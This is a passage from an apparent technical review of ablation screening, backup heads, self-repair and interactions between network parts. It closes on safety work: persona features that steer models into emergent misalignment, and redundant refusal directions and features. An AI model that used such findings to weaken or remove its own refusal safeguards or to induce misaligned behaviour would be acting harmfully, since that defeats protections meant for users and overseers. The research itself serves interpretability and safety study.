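Restoring L9H9 in a corrupted run raises the preference for the right name by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Removing it from a clean run lowers the preference by only 0.294, because the rest of the network makes up most of the loss. Restoring L9H6 also raises the preference, but so does removing it from a clean run. A screen that kept only heads whose removal lowers the preference would therefore discard this name mover, while one that ranked heads by the absolute size of the effect would keep it in ninth place.

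Four of the backups behave like name movers. They rank between 4th and 12th by PIE, but by NIE three of them rank 15th, 20th and 21st, and the fourth, L9H0, ranks 128th. So a screen that kept the top 26 heads by NIE would miss only L9H0 among these four.

A denoising screen misses different heads. Of the nine heads that detect repetition, only L5H5 stays in the top 26, and L8H6 drops from first place to 133rd. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads has little effect while the others are still responding to that prompt. Denoising therefore hides the joint requirement among these heads.

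Using both rankings recovers most of what either one misses. In the published ranks, 23 of the 26 circuit heads are in the top 26 by at least one measure. The other three, L10H7 and two more heads that hurt performance, are among the four most harmful heads by NIE, so a screen that also looked for large negative effects would find them. However, a cutoff of 26 is an obvious choice only for someone who already knows the size of the circuit.

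### Which heads replace the name movers

A negative INT shows that a head's work overlaps with something else in the network, but doesn't identify what it overlaps with. To find out, Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the three name movers and measured the effects of the other heads again. The effect of L10H2, the layer 10 head described at the start, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup. Among the four backups that behave like name movers, only L10H6's effect rose clearly, by 0.10. The effects of the other three changed by no more than 0.02.

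L10H10 is one of those three, and its INT is clearly negative. But its effect is only about 0.10 without the name movers, compared with 0.48 in the corrupted run, so something other than the name movers must account for most of that difference. The list of backups was also rough, because the original team included heads whose direct effect passed a 2% threshold once the name movers were removed, and described that choice as arbitrary.

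Some of the heads whose effects changed most had large effects to begin with. Removing the backup L11H2 from the intact network improves performance by 0.36, but removing it after the name movers lowers performance by 0.24. For L10H7, the effect of removal goes from an improvement of 1.25 to a loss of 0.27. A screen that ranked heads by absolute effect would keep both.

L10H7 also shows that a positive interaction need not mean that one part can replace another. Removing L10H7 normally improves performance by 1.25, but by only 0.62 once L8H6 is gone, so the interaction between the two heads is +0.63. The interaction is positive because L10H7's harmful effect depends on information from L8H6, not because L8H6 is a backup for L10H7.

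Backup relationships can also involve whole MLP layers. On the years task, removing one early MLP alone lowered the preference for correct years by 0.374, and removing the next alone lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. Single removals therefore reveal both layers but understate their combined effect.

Large groups of heads can also interact strongly. Removing the 26 heads of the names circuit lowered the preference for the right name by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads while the circuit was intact lowered the preference by 1.44. Once the circuit was gone, those heads pushed the model towards the wrong name, so removing them raised the preference by 1.08.

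### Self-repair

The names circuit is a small example of self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for the removal of an earlier one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion weights. They tested the model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball).

For each layer, they measured the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred answer. They also measured how much that score dropped when they removed the layer. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer also takes away information that later layers use. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller.

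Later layers compensated for the removed part. When McGrath and colleagues removed the attention part of layer 18 on one prompt, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together offset about 70% of the loss. The team that mapped the names circuit had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But McGrath's model was trained without dropout, so backups must have some other cause as well.

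If compensation restores 70% of every loss, a part needs a direct effect about 3.3 times as large to pass the same screen. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the remaining 30% is usually still noticeable. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, add that a few parts tend to matter far more than the rest, so even a large proportional reduction may not change which ones a search finds. They warn that the search will still miss parts whose loss is fully compensated, and may miss parts whose effects are close to the cutoff.

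Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads rather than whole layers and used a broad sample of ordinary training text. Self-repair occurred in several model families, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the later layers overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of this repair comes from rescaling rather than backups. Before a transformer produces its output, it divides the running total by a measure of that total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rescaling can also create a positive interaction between two heads that merely push the output in the same direction, so an exhaustive search would find many weak interactions that don't involve backups.

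Another part of the repair comes from a small number of neurons that normally counteract an attention head and do so less when it is removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most self-repair works this way. On their account, a backup already opposes another part while that part is working and opposes it less once it is removed, rather than switching on when it fails.

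They tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons gradually between their activations on a true statement and on a matching false one. They described the position by λ, which is 1 at the normal activation, 0 halfway and −1 at the activation from the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 other units, mostly neurons, contributed to the right verdict. A unit that switches on only after a failure should stay flat and then rise, while a unit with a constant influence should follow a straight line:

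contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 units. It was negative for 52 of them, so these units contributed more as the core's signal weakened. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the contributions at two intermediate values fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. On the names task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

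Under this account, a screen can still miss backups. In the intact network, λ is 1 and the unit contributes own + γ. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the contribution is zero, so a screen would discard the unit even though it contributes 0.5 once the core's signal is gone. If own is 0 and γ is still −0.5, the unit contributes −0.5, which opposes the right answer, and a screen that ranks by absolute size could keep it. Ahmad and colleagues found some units that opposed the right verdict in the intact network and others that had no effect.

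The straight lines may also depend on the setting. Ahmad and colleagues read the main verdict at a single word and chose units whose outputs were linked to words such as "true" and "false". Rushing and Nanda saw far less regular behaviour in ordinary text and thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Why more exact measurements do not solve the problem

In the earlier OR example, M = 1 − xy, each part had zero gradient and zero single effect in the clean run. A third part with no influence on the output would get the same scores. After one of the OR's two parts is removed, removing the other lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing the irrelevant part still does nothing.

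Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proved that a perfect backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activation, gradient and single effect in the intact network. When they do, no score calculated from those three quantities can distinguish them, however precise the measurements. The researcher has to change the background, for example by denoising.

Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small. The model's preference for the right name fell only slightly, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

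They then tested how well different scores distinguished the eight backups from the other heads. The table gives the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen head of another kind, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | Background | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
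| Growth in a head's effect after removing the name movers | Intact, then without the name movers | 0.941 |

The exact measurement did slightly worse than the two gradient estimates. The benefit came from comparing each head's effect in two backgrounds. The choice of background also mattered. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the probability fell to about 0.40. Normalisation doesn't explain the result either, because holding it fixed raised the figure from 0.941 to 0.983.

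Only eight of the 141 candidates are backups, so the top of the list can include other heads even when this figure is high. The average precision, which measures how free the top of the list is of other heads, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for AtP*. The result doesn't contradict the three backups that barely responded in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, because Gong and colleagues set activations to zero instead of patching them and measured changes in the whole output distribution instead of the preference for one name.

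Their method also needs a primary set to remove. The names task had one because the name movers are visible in the intact network, even though noising understates their effect. If two parts can replace each other completely, intervening on either one alone has no effect, so a screen gives no reason to remove either one first.

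## Do strong interactions in trained networks come with strong single effects?

Screening by single effects could still find most of the important interactions if parts that fully replace each other were rare. In yeast, genes with larger single defects tend to have more interactions, which gives some reason to hope for the same in trained networks. Experiments on networks partly support this, but most tested only parts the researchers had already selected, and a few found strong interactions between parts with almost no single effect.

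### Interactions among words and image patches

The best evidence for heredity comes from a model's inputs, not its internal parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, looked for interactions between the words of a text, or between the words of a caption and the patches of an image. Their method has four steps:

1. Hide a random selection of the inputs, each with probability one half, and record the model's output. Repeat this thousands of times.
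2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from the list of visible inputs. These are small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients, one for each set of inputs that influences the prediction.
4. Keep the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to predict the output as well as the full set did.

The coefficient for a set T is

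F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| f(S)

where n is the number of inputs, f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are visible, and the sum runs over all 2ⁿ possible sets S. For a single input, −2F is the average effect of showing it, over every combination of the other inputs. For a pair, 4F is the average interaction.

Before building this method, the team checked whether interactions come with lower-order effects. They used SPEX, an older method that assumes only that few interactions matter, and ran it on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images until its coefficients explained more than 90% of the variation in the output. For each of the k largest coefficients, they calculated what share of the sets formed by removing one input also had coefficients among the k largest. The average of these shares, which they call the direct subset rate, stayed above 80% on both tasks as they varied k.

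A rate of 80% averages over single inputs as well as interactions, so the rate for interactions alone can be much lower. A single input scores 1 whenever the constant term is on the list. In an example from Butler and colleagues, the list contains the constant, inputs 1 and 2, and the pair {1, 3}. Only one of the pair's two parents is on the list, but the rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4, or 7/8. If 40% of a list were pairs with only one parent on the list and the rest were single inputs, the rate would be 80%.

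Two further measures support weak heredity better than strong heredity. Nearly 100% of the coefficients could be reached by adding one input at a time without leaving the list, so nearly every pair had at least one parent. The share of coefficients with all their subsets on the list was lower and fell somewhat as k grew. Long lists make both kinds of heredity easier to satisfy. A captioned image has only 60 to 85 inputs, so a list of 200 coefficients could include the single effect of every input, and every pair would then have both parents.

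The boosted trees also rely on heredity. A decision tree splits on one variable at a time, using whichever split most improves its predictions. If two inputs form an XOR, splitting on either one alone improves nothing, so there is no basis for making the first split. Butler and colleagues tested this on artificial functions made of ten random five-way interactions with no lower-order terms, and the trees did poorly. On real models, the trees explained the output better than a linear model did and needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX. Trees must therefore be able to learn most of the variation in those outputs.

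Other tools build heredity in more directly. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders that rebuild a layer's activations from products of two or three features as well as from single features. Adding the products improved text classification with the features by about 8% on average. But the design gives single features more capacity than products and forms both from the same projection of the features, so the results can't show whether interactions would have come with single effects without these constraints.

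Butler and colleagues also applied their method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions on American history. They took the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers, switched off 5,000 random subsets and recorded the accuracy on 120 questions. They fitted their model to these results, used it to choose which heads to keep, and tested the choice on the remaining 111 questions. These heads preserved more accuracy than heads chosen with a linear model, in early, middle and late layers. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for much more of the variation in deeper layers than in earlier ones.

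Interactions between heads therefore matter for pruning, but the team did not test whether these interactions come with single effects. It measured its hierarchy rates only on words and image patches.

### Why training might build interactions in steps

There is a theoretical reason to expect heredity. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied how networks learn functions of inputs that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. With this coding, the product x₁x₂ is an XOR, because it is −1 exactly when the two inputs differ. A product of ten inputs is a ten-way version of the same thing, called a parity. They compared this parity with a "staircase", in which each term adds one input to the term before:

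S₁₀ = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀

The staircase and the parity each depended on ten of 30 inputs. A five-layer network learned the staircase almost perfectly, but the same network with the same training settings made no progress on the parity.

Training works by small improvements, but on the parity, even a guess that includes nine of the ten relevant inputs has zero correlation with the answer, the same as a random guess. In the staircase, x₁ correlates with the output on its own. A network that has learned x₁ can use it to learn x₁x₂, then x₁x₂x₃, and so on. Abbe and colleagues tracked the Fourier coefficients during training and found that the network learned the terms in that order.

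*The staircase property* (2021) proves that a network can efficiently learn any function with few terms if every interaction in it has a parent, meaning another term with all but one of the same inputs. The proof covers an unusual training procedure that adjusts one neuron at a time. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) gives a related condition for two-layer networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. The condition is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning when the amount of training grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) extends the theory to functions whose interactions can add more than one new input at a time.

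This only partly supports a two-stage search, because an interaction needs just one parent to be part of a staircase. In S₁₀, x₂ has no average effect, so a screen that requires both inputs to pass would discard the pair x₁x₂.

The argument is also weakest for pairwise interactions. Abbe and colleagues note that networks can learn parities of a small, fixed number of inputs efficiently. Thirty inputs form only 435 pairs, compared with 30,045,015 sets of ten. A network can learn an XOR of two inputs without first learning anything about either one alone, so training doesn't guarantee that either input in a pairwise interaction has a single effect.

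### When one input alone says nothing

The theory is about inputs, but an interpretability screen tests parts inside the network, and inputs can interact even when the parts do not. Suppose a network computes the XOR of a and b, each 0 or 1, with two neurons. The first neuron outputs a + b, and the second outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the first neuron minus twice the second, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four possible inputs without any interaction between the neurons.

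If the four inputs are equally common, neither a nor b has any average effect on the output, although the two interact. But removing the first neuron lowers the average output by 1, and removing the second raises it by 0.5, so a screen for single effects would find both neurons. Removing both lowers the average output by 0.5, which is the sum of the two changes, so the neurons don't interact.

Modular addition, such as adding months, is a more realistic case. Five months after October is March, because the count starts again after December. If the starting month and the number of months to add are both random, knowing only one of them leaves all twelve answers equally likely.

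Feucht and colleagues had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that do base-10 addition and that the model reuses for questions about hours, months and weekdays. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) checked whether a gradient estimate of single effects would find these neurons. They averaged the absolute value of the estimate over 256 prompts per task and took the top 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons.

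| Task | Known neurons | Found in the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 28 | 17 |
| Hours | 26 | 20 |
| Months | 16 | 13 |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 |

A random choice of 40 neurons would include fewer than one of the known neurons on average. A single-effect screen can therefore do well even on a task where neither input has a single effect, though it still missed 11 of the 28 addition neurons. The comparison may also be too favourable to the screen, because Feucht and colleagues picked neurons whose output weights line up with the directions that carry the answer. Such neurons tend to have a direct influence, and a list made another way might include more neurons that a screen would miss.

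### Random masking is not one-at-a-time ablation

The high hierarchy rates in *ProxySPEX* may be weaker evidence for screening parts by ablation than they seem, because the two methods measure single effects against different backgrounds. *ProxySPEX* averages each input's effect over backgrounds in which about half the inputs are missing, while an ablation screen removes one part from an otherwise intact network.

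The two are related by a simple formula. If f is the measured behaviour and D(i) is the drop from removing part i from the intact network, then

D(i) = 2 Σ (−1)^|T| F(T)

where the sum runs over every set T that contains i. With only two parts, this becomes

D(1) = −2F({1}) + 2F({1,2})

The first term is the part's average effect, and the second is a correction for its interaction with the other part.

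| Rule | F({1}) and F({2}) | F({1,2}) | D(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −¼ | ¼ | 1 |
| OR | −¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | −½ | −1 |

An OR satisfies strong heredity under random masking, because both single coefficients are as large as the pair's. But the two terms of D(1) are ½ and −½, which cancel, so ablating either part alone from the intact network has no effect. A network full of backups could therefore score 100% on every hierarchy measure in *ProxySPEX* even though an ablation screen would miss those backups. An XOR has no single effects under random masking, but ablation would find both of its parts.

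Researchers who want to rely on those hierarchy rates should screen parts by their average effect over random backgrounds. This screen can still miss parts that belong to a large group of backups. When any one of m parts is enough, a part matters only if all the others are off, so its average effect is 1/2^(m−1). This is 0.5 for two parts and about 0.03 for six.

Another line of work defines interactions from the opposite starting point, with the whole input hidden. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network's output depends on relatively few interactions between its inputs if three conditions hold. The network must have no interactions above a certain size, its average confidence must rise as more of the input becomes visible, and its confidence must not fall too sharply when parts of the input are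 hidden.

This result concerns the number of interactions and doesn't imply heredity. An AND of two inputs, measured from a fully hidden input, has only one nonzero term, which belongs to the pair, because showing either input alone doesn't change the output. A function can therefore be as sparse as possible and have no single effects on this measure.

### Testing every subset of a small group

A group of 12 parts has only 4,096 subsets, so researchers can measure every combination instead of estimating the interactions from a sample. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) did this for questions that take two steps to answer, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to work out that the main character is Simba before it can answer "Scar".

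For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. Replacing all 12 usually made the models give the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then measured how much replacing each of the 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons lowered the model's preference for the right answer over the intermediate one, and compared this with the sum of the single effects of the neurons in that subset.

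| Model | Questions | Fit of the additive prediction (R²) | Slope | Pairs with a clear interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 4 of 726 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 7 of 726 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 11 of 660 |

Only about 1% of pairs had a clear interaction, so single effects were a good guide to how these neurons behave together. However, an interaction counted as clear only if it reached 5% of the whole group's effect, or three times the numerical noise if that was larger, and smaller interactions can add up. The slope of 0.78 for Qwen means that subsets typically had 22% less effect than the sum of their single effects. If the full group falls short by that much, an average interaction of about −0.4% of the group's effect across its 66 pairs would account for the gap, which is less than a tenth of the threshold.

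The result also depends on what researchers measure. The preference for the right answer changed smoothly as Yavuz replaced more neurons, but the answer itself changes only when the preference crosses zero. Replacing all 12 neurons reversed the preference on 28 questions across the three models. On 20 of these, replacing any single neuron did not reverse it, and the smallest subset that did had between two and eight neurons. On those 20 questions, screening neurons by their effect on the preference would have ranked most of them sensibly, but screening only for a changed answer would have discarded them all.

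In a separate experiment on capital cities, Qwen3-0.6B gave an even cleaner result, with an R² of 0.99 and no interacting pairs. But the 12 neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, and swapping in their values from other questions changed almost nothing. They supplied a roughly constant signal that the model needed to answer, so their additivity is weak evidence about parts that process a question's content.

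Shilov and colleagues found a much less additive group. Their method searches Llama-3.1-8B for small sets of neurons that recur together across many prompts. One set of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The team removed all the other neurons in those six layers, except four that are active on most prompts, then tested all 64 subsets of the six and measured the damage by KL divergence.

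| Neurons removed | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None of the six | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| The layer 14 neuron and the layer 5 neuron | 0.65 |
| Those two and the layer 12 neuron | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Removing the layer 14 and layer 5 neurons together raised the divergence by 0.59, while removing either alone raised it by at most about 0.01. The two neurons therefore have an interaction of at least 0.57 and almost no single effects. Using KL divergence as the metric explains only a little of this interaction. Near zero, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the predictions, so two equal small changes in the same direction raise it about four times as much as one. That would bring the divergence to about 0.10, but it reached 0.65.

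The layer 14 neuron is weak in some backgrounds, but with the other five neurons removed, it lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68 by itself. Testing the neurons one at a time with the others removed would have found it.

A gradient score helped find these six neurons, which is surprising because removing any one of them alone does little damage. The reason may be that Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer on each prompt, however low their scores were. A screen with a fixed threshold could have dropped these six. Other groups behaved differently. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so any screen would have kept that neuron.

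### Mistaking a joint requirement for redundancy

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, described earlier, draws a much stronger conclusion about interactions. In 94.1% of its measurements, removing three features together had a smaller effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The paper concludes from this that the model has no AND gates, meaning gates that need several features from a pathway to be present at once.

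The data can't support that conclusion, because ablating an AND gives exactly this pattern. The study's main measure divides the effect of removing all three features by the sum of the three single effects, and ratios above 1 count as synergy.

| Arrangement | Effect of removing one feature | Effect of removing all three | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three needed (AND) | 1 | 1 | ⅓ |
| Each supplies a third | ⅓ | 1 | 1 |
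| Any one is enough (OR) | 0 | 1 | Infinite |

If all three features are necessary, removing any one of them does all the damage. The average ratio within a pathway was 0.59 for groups of three and about 0.74 for pairs. Both values fall between what an AND and simple addition would give. For example, if a third of the joint effect came from an AND and the rest from separate contributions, the ratios would be 0.60 and 0.70. The paper also found that removing the third feature did very little once the first two were gone. It interprets this as a sign of redundancy, but an AND would produce the same result.

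Each of the eight groups contained one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, with the same or related biological labels, so the three could easily be successive steps in one computation. The near absence of ratios above 1 is more notable, because it is evidence against backups among these features. This result favors screening by single effects, since the interactions that occurred involved features with visible single effects.

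*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* is ambiguous in the same way. Its one clear interaction involved attention heads and neurons in the medical model AlphaMed-8B, where the single effects added up to about 7.6 and the joint effect was about 5.8. The interaction appeared in the model with the largest effects in the study, as heredity would predict, but nobody has repeated the measurement.

### Strong interactions between weak parts

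The clearest violation of heredity is still the pair of rows in DNABERT-2 that cause almost no damage when removed alone and 2.04 when removed together. Besides measuring that pair, Tzanakakis and colleagues took ten rows with unusually large activations and removed them in 118 different combinations. They fit two models of the damage, one with only single effects and one that also included all 45 pairwise interactions, and tested both on held-out combinations.

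With the rows fully deleted, adding the pairwise terms raised the R² of the predictions from 0.58 to 0.79. With the rows halved, it rose from 0.52 to 0.89. The model with interactions had the smaller average error in all 100 splits of the data. The pair with the joint effect of 2.04 had the largest of the 45 interaction terms under both deletion and halving, even though the data did not include the experiment that removed only those two rows.

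The SmolLM2-1.7B result is less of a problem for screening. In that model, removing a nearly harmless row cancels the damage from removing another row in the same layer. Tzanakakis and colleagues tested three rows in this layer. Removing row 227 alone raised the loss by 698.9%, row 161 by 287.2% and row 749 by 2.2%.

| Rows removed | Rise in loss | Sum of the single rises | Interaction (percentage points) |
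|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 866.6% | 986.1% | −119.5 |
| 227 and 749 | 772.9% | 701.1% | +71.8 |
| 161 and 749 | 2.1% | 289.4% | −287.3 |

A screen with a 10% threshold would keep rows 227 and 161 and drop row 749. If it required both rows in a pair to pass, it would test only the first pair and miss the strongest of the three interactions. If it required only one row to pass, it would test all three pairs. SmolLM2 therefore violates strong heredity but not weak heredity, while the DNABERT-2 pair violates both.

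The weights may offer another way to find rows like 749. Of the 19,900 pairs among the 200 rows with the largest weights in that layer, rows 161 and 749 point in the most similar directions, and rows 227 and 749 point in the most opposed. Nobody has shown that similar weights predict interactions elsewhere.

Tzanakakis and colleagues describe these results as proof that such interactions exist in a single model, not as estimates of how common they are. Deleting a whole row of weights is also a drastic change, and only halving the DNABERT-2 rows would produce a much weaker violation.

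### How the choice of parts limits the evidence

To find out whether strong interactions usually involve parts with strong single effects, researchers have to test parts with weak ones too. Most studies of interactions inside networks rarely or never did this.

| Study | What the researchers tested together | How they chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Butler and colleagues | Words and image patches, and 96 attention heads | Took every input, and every head in three layers |
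| Yavuz | 12 neurons per question | Measured and estimated single effects |
| Shilov and colleagues | 6 neurons | Gradient scores, then how often the neurons scored highly together |
| *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping* | 8 groups of three features | Shared biological labels |
| Tzanakakis and colleagues | 10 rows in one model, 3 in another | Large activations |
| *Gotta Catch them all* | Pairs of attention heads | Links to the same kind of sycophancy |

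Yavuz selected the six neurons with the largest measured effects, then the next six by a gradient estimate of effect. Yavuz added the second six to avoid excluding neurons that are weak alone, but the gradient estimate also measures single effects. Yavuz acknowledges that the selection may miss neurons that matter only in combination. The finding that about 1% of pairs interact therefore applies only to neurons that passed this screen. Nobody measured the rate among neurons that failed it, so the two rates can't be compared.

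Choosing parts by activation or by label can reveal interactions that screening by single effects would miss. The researchers found the DNABERT-2 pair because they chose rows by activation, not by the damage each one caused. But these methods can also miss important parts. In the single-cell model, eight of the 20 features with the most connections in layer 5 had no biological label, so a search that required labels would have excluded them.

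Only Butler and colleagues avoided preselection, and their evidence for heredity comes from randomly masking words and image patches. Their experiment on attention heads comes closest to providing the missing evidence. It included heads with no single effect and took about two and a half hours on one processor for each group of 96 heads. But they fitted the results with boosted trees, which tend to miss interactions between heads that have no single effects.

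Even rare interactions among parts with weak single effects can be numerous in total, as the calculation with the engineers' rates showed. The six layers that contain the "an" neurons have 86,016 neurons, which form 3.7 billion pairs. If one pair in a million interacted strongly but neither neuron had an effect on its own, those layers would contain about 3,700 such pairs, and a random sample of 1,000 pairs would almost certainly include none of them.

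## Unsafe behaviour: what single-effect screens find and miss

Some unsafe behaviours have a single feature that strongly controls them, and screening by single effects is a good way to find it. Such a screen is less reliable for finding everything that can produce an unsafe behaviour, or everything that prevents one.

### Features that control misalignment one at a time

Training a language model on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched OpenAI's GPT-4o for the features behind it in two stages:

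1. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activation on 44 test prompts rose after the harmful training, and kept 1,000.
2. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 in turn, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.

The strongest of the ten responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in models that had received harmful training. The change in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Its activation also gave early warning, rising when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the standard test still showed no misalignment.

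The four strongest features ranked 10th, 31st, 55th and 89th in the first stage, but the other six ranked between 249th and 573rd. A cutoff of 200 would have kept only the four strongest.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did use a cutoff of 200 when they repeated the search in four open models, keeping the features that rose most after harmful training in each of three subjects (medicine, law and security). They then read descriptions of these features and chose 25 to 39 per model that seemed related to misalignment, such as sarcasm, manipulation or requests to ignore safety rules.

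| Model | Features steered | Features that caused misalignment | Misaligned answers, best feature | Misaligned answers, harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 24.6% |

In three of the four models, steering with one feature produced more misalignment than the harmful training itself. These are very large single effects.

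A feature's rank within the 200 did not predict how well it steered the model, so there is no obvious reason to expect useful features to stop at rank 200. Choosing features by their descriptions could also miss useful ones. Two of the ten features in GPT-4o represent miscellaneous fiction and first-person prose, which few people would pick as likely causes of misalignment.

Vetter and colleagues compared the features they chose with 50 random features per model. In the three models for which they give averages, the highest misalignment rate each random feature produced averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. This shows that the descriptions helped. But the random features came from the same pool of 200, so the comparison doesn't test the features that the activation ranking had already discarded.

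Steering a feature up and steering it down also had different effects. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the feature that best caused misalignment when steered up in an aligned model did not reliably remove it when steered down in a misaligned one. This would be expected if a behaviour has several sufficient causes, because the others can still produce it after one is removed. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtracting a feature works best when it matches the cause of the particular model's misalignment.

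### Refusal and its redundant safeguards

Refusal of harmful requests appears even simpler to control. Work from 2024 found that, in each of many open models, a single direction in the activations controls refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) then found individual features that affect refusal in two chat models.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of criminal requests, of questions with missing information and of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, while some others were almost unrelated. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse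 more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusal.

They explained this by looking at features in a sparse autoencoder. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active on prompts that called for refusal than on prompts that did not. Many of the top features were shared by several kinds of refusal, and a long tail of others were specific to particular subjects or styles.

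A single direction can have a strong effect even when the features that feed it are redundant. Suppose that any of three features can push the activations far enough along the refusal direction to cause refusal. Removing one feature changes nothing because the other two remain, while blocking the direction stops all three. Screening features one at a time would therefore discard all three, although screening directions would find the one they act through.

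In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of such redundancy, with signs that some refusal features may stay dormant unless earlier ones are suppressed. A dormant feature would also score zero in Joad and colleagues' ranking, because it is no more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. In Joad and colleagues' own experiments, Llama's refusals largely persisted when they suppressed one safety direction, which they took as a sign of redundant paths. The refusals might also have persisted because that direction was a poor estimate of the one Llama uses.

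By contrast, *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* gives evidence against a complete second route to refusal among the components left out. In four open models, between 28% and 48% of the attention and MLP components were enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect of steering towards refusal. Steering only the remaining components mostly failed to produce refusal. The experiment does not rule out backups that act only after a safeguard fails, because it induced refusal rather than removing it.

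A hidden backup of a safeguard is useful, but a safety team that misses it may think refusal is more fragile than it is, or may damage the backup in later training without noticing any change in behaviour.

### Pair tests among the neurons behind refusal

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, directly measured interactions between neurons that control a safety behaviour. They began with a quick screen. For refusal, their measure of behaviour was

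F = average score of refusal words − average score of compliance words

where the scores are those the model gives to candidates for the first word of its answer. They ran each harmful prompt twice, once as written and once with small changes that interfere with the model's recognition of the harmful topic. Each MLP neuron then received the score

cₙ × Δaₙ

where Δaₙ is the change in its activation between the two runs and cₙ is how strongly its output weights push F up or down. This takes two forward passes per prompt for all neurons together. But cₙ covers only a neuron's direct path to the output, so a neuron that works through later layers can get a low score even if removing it would matter a great deal.

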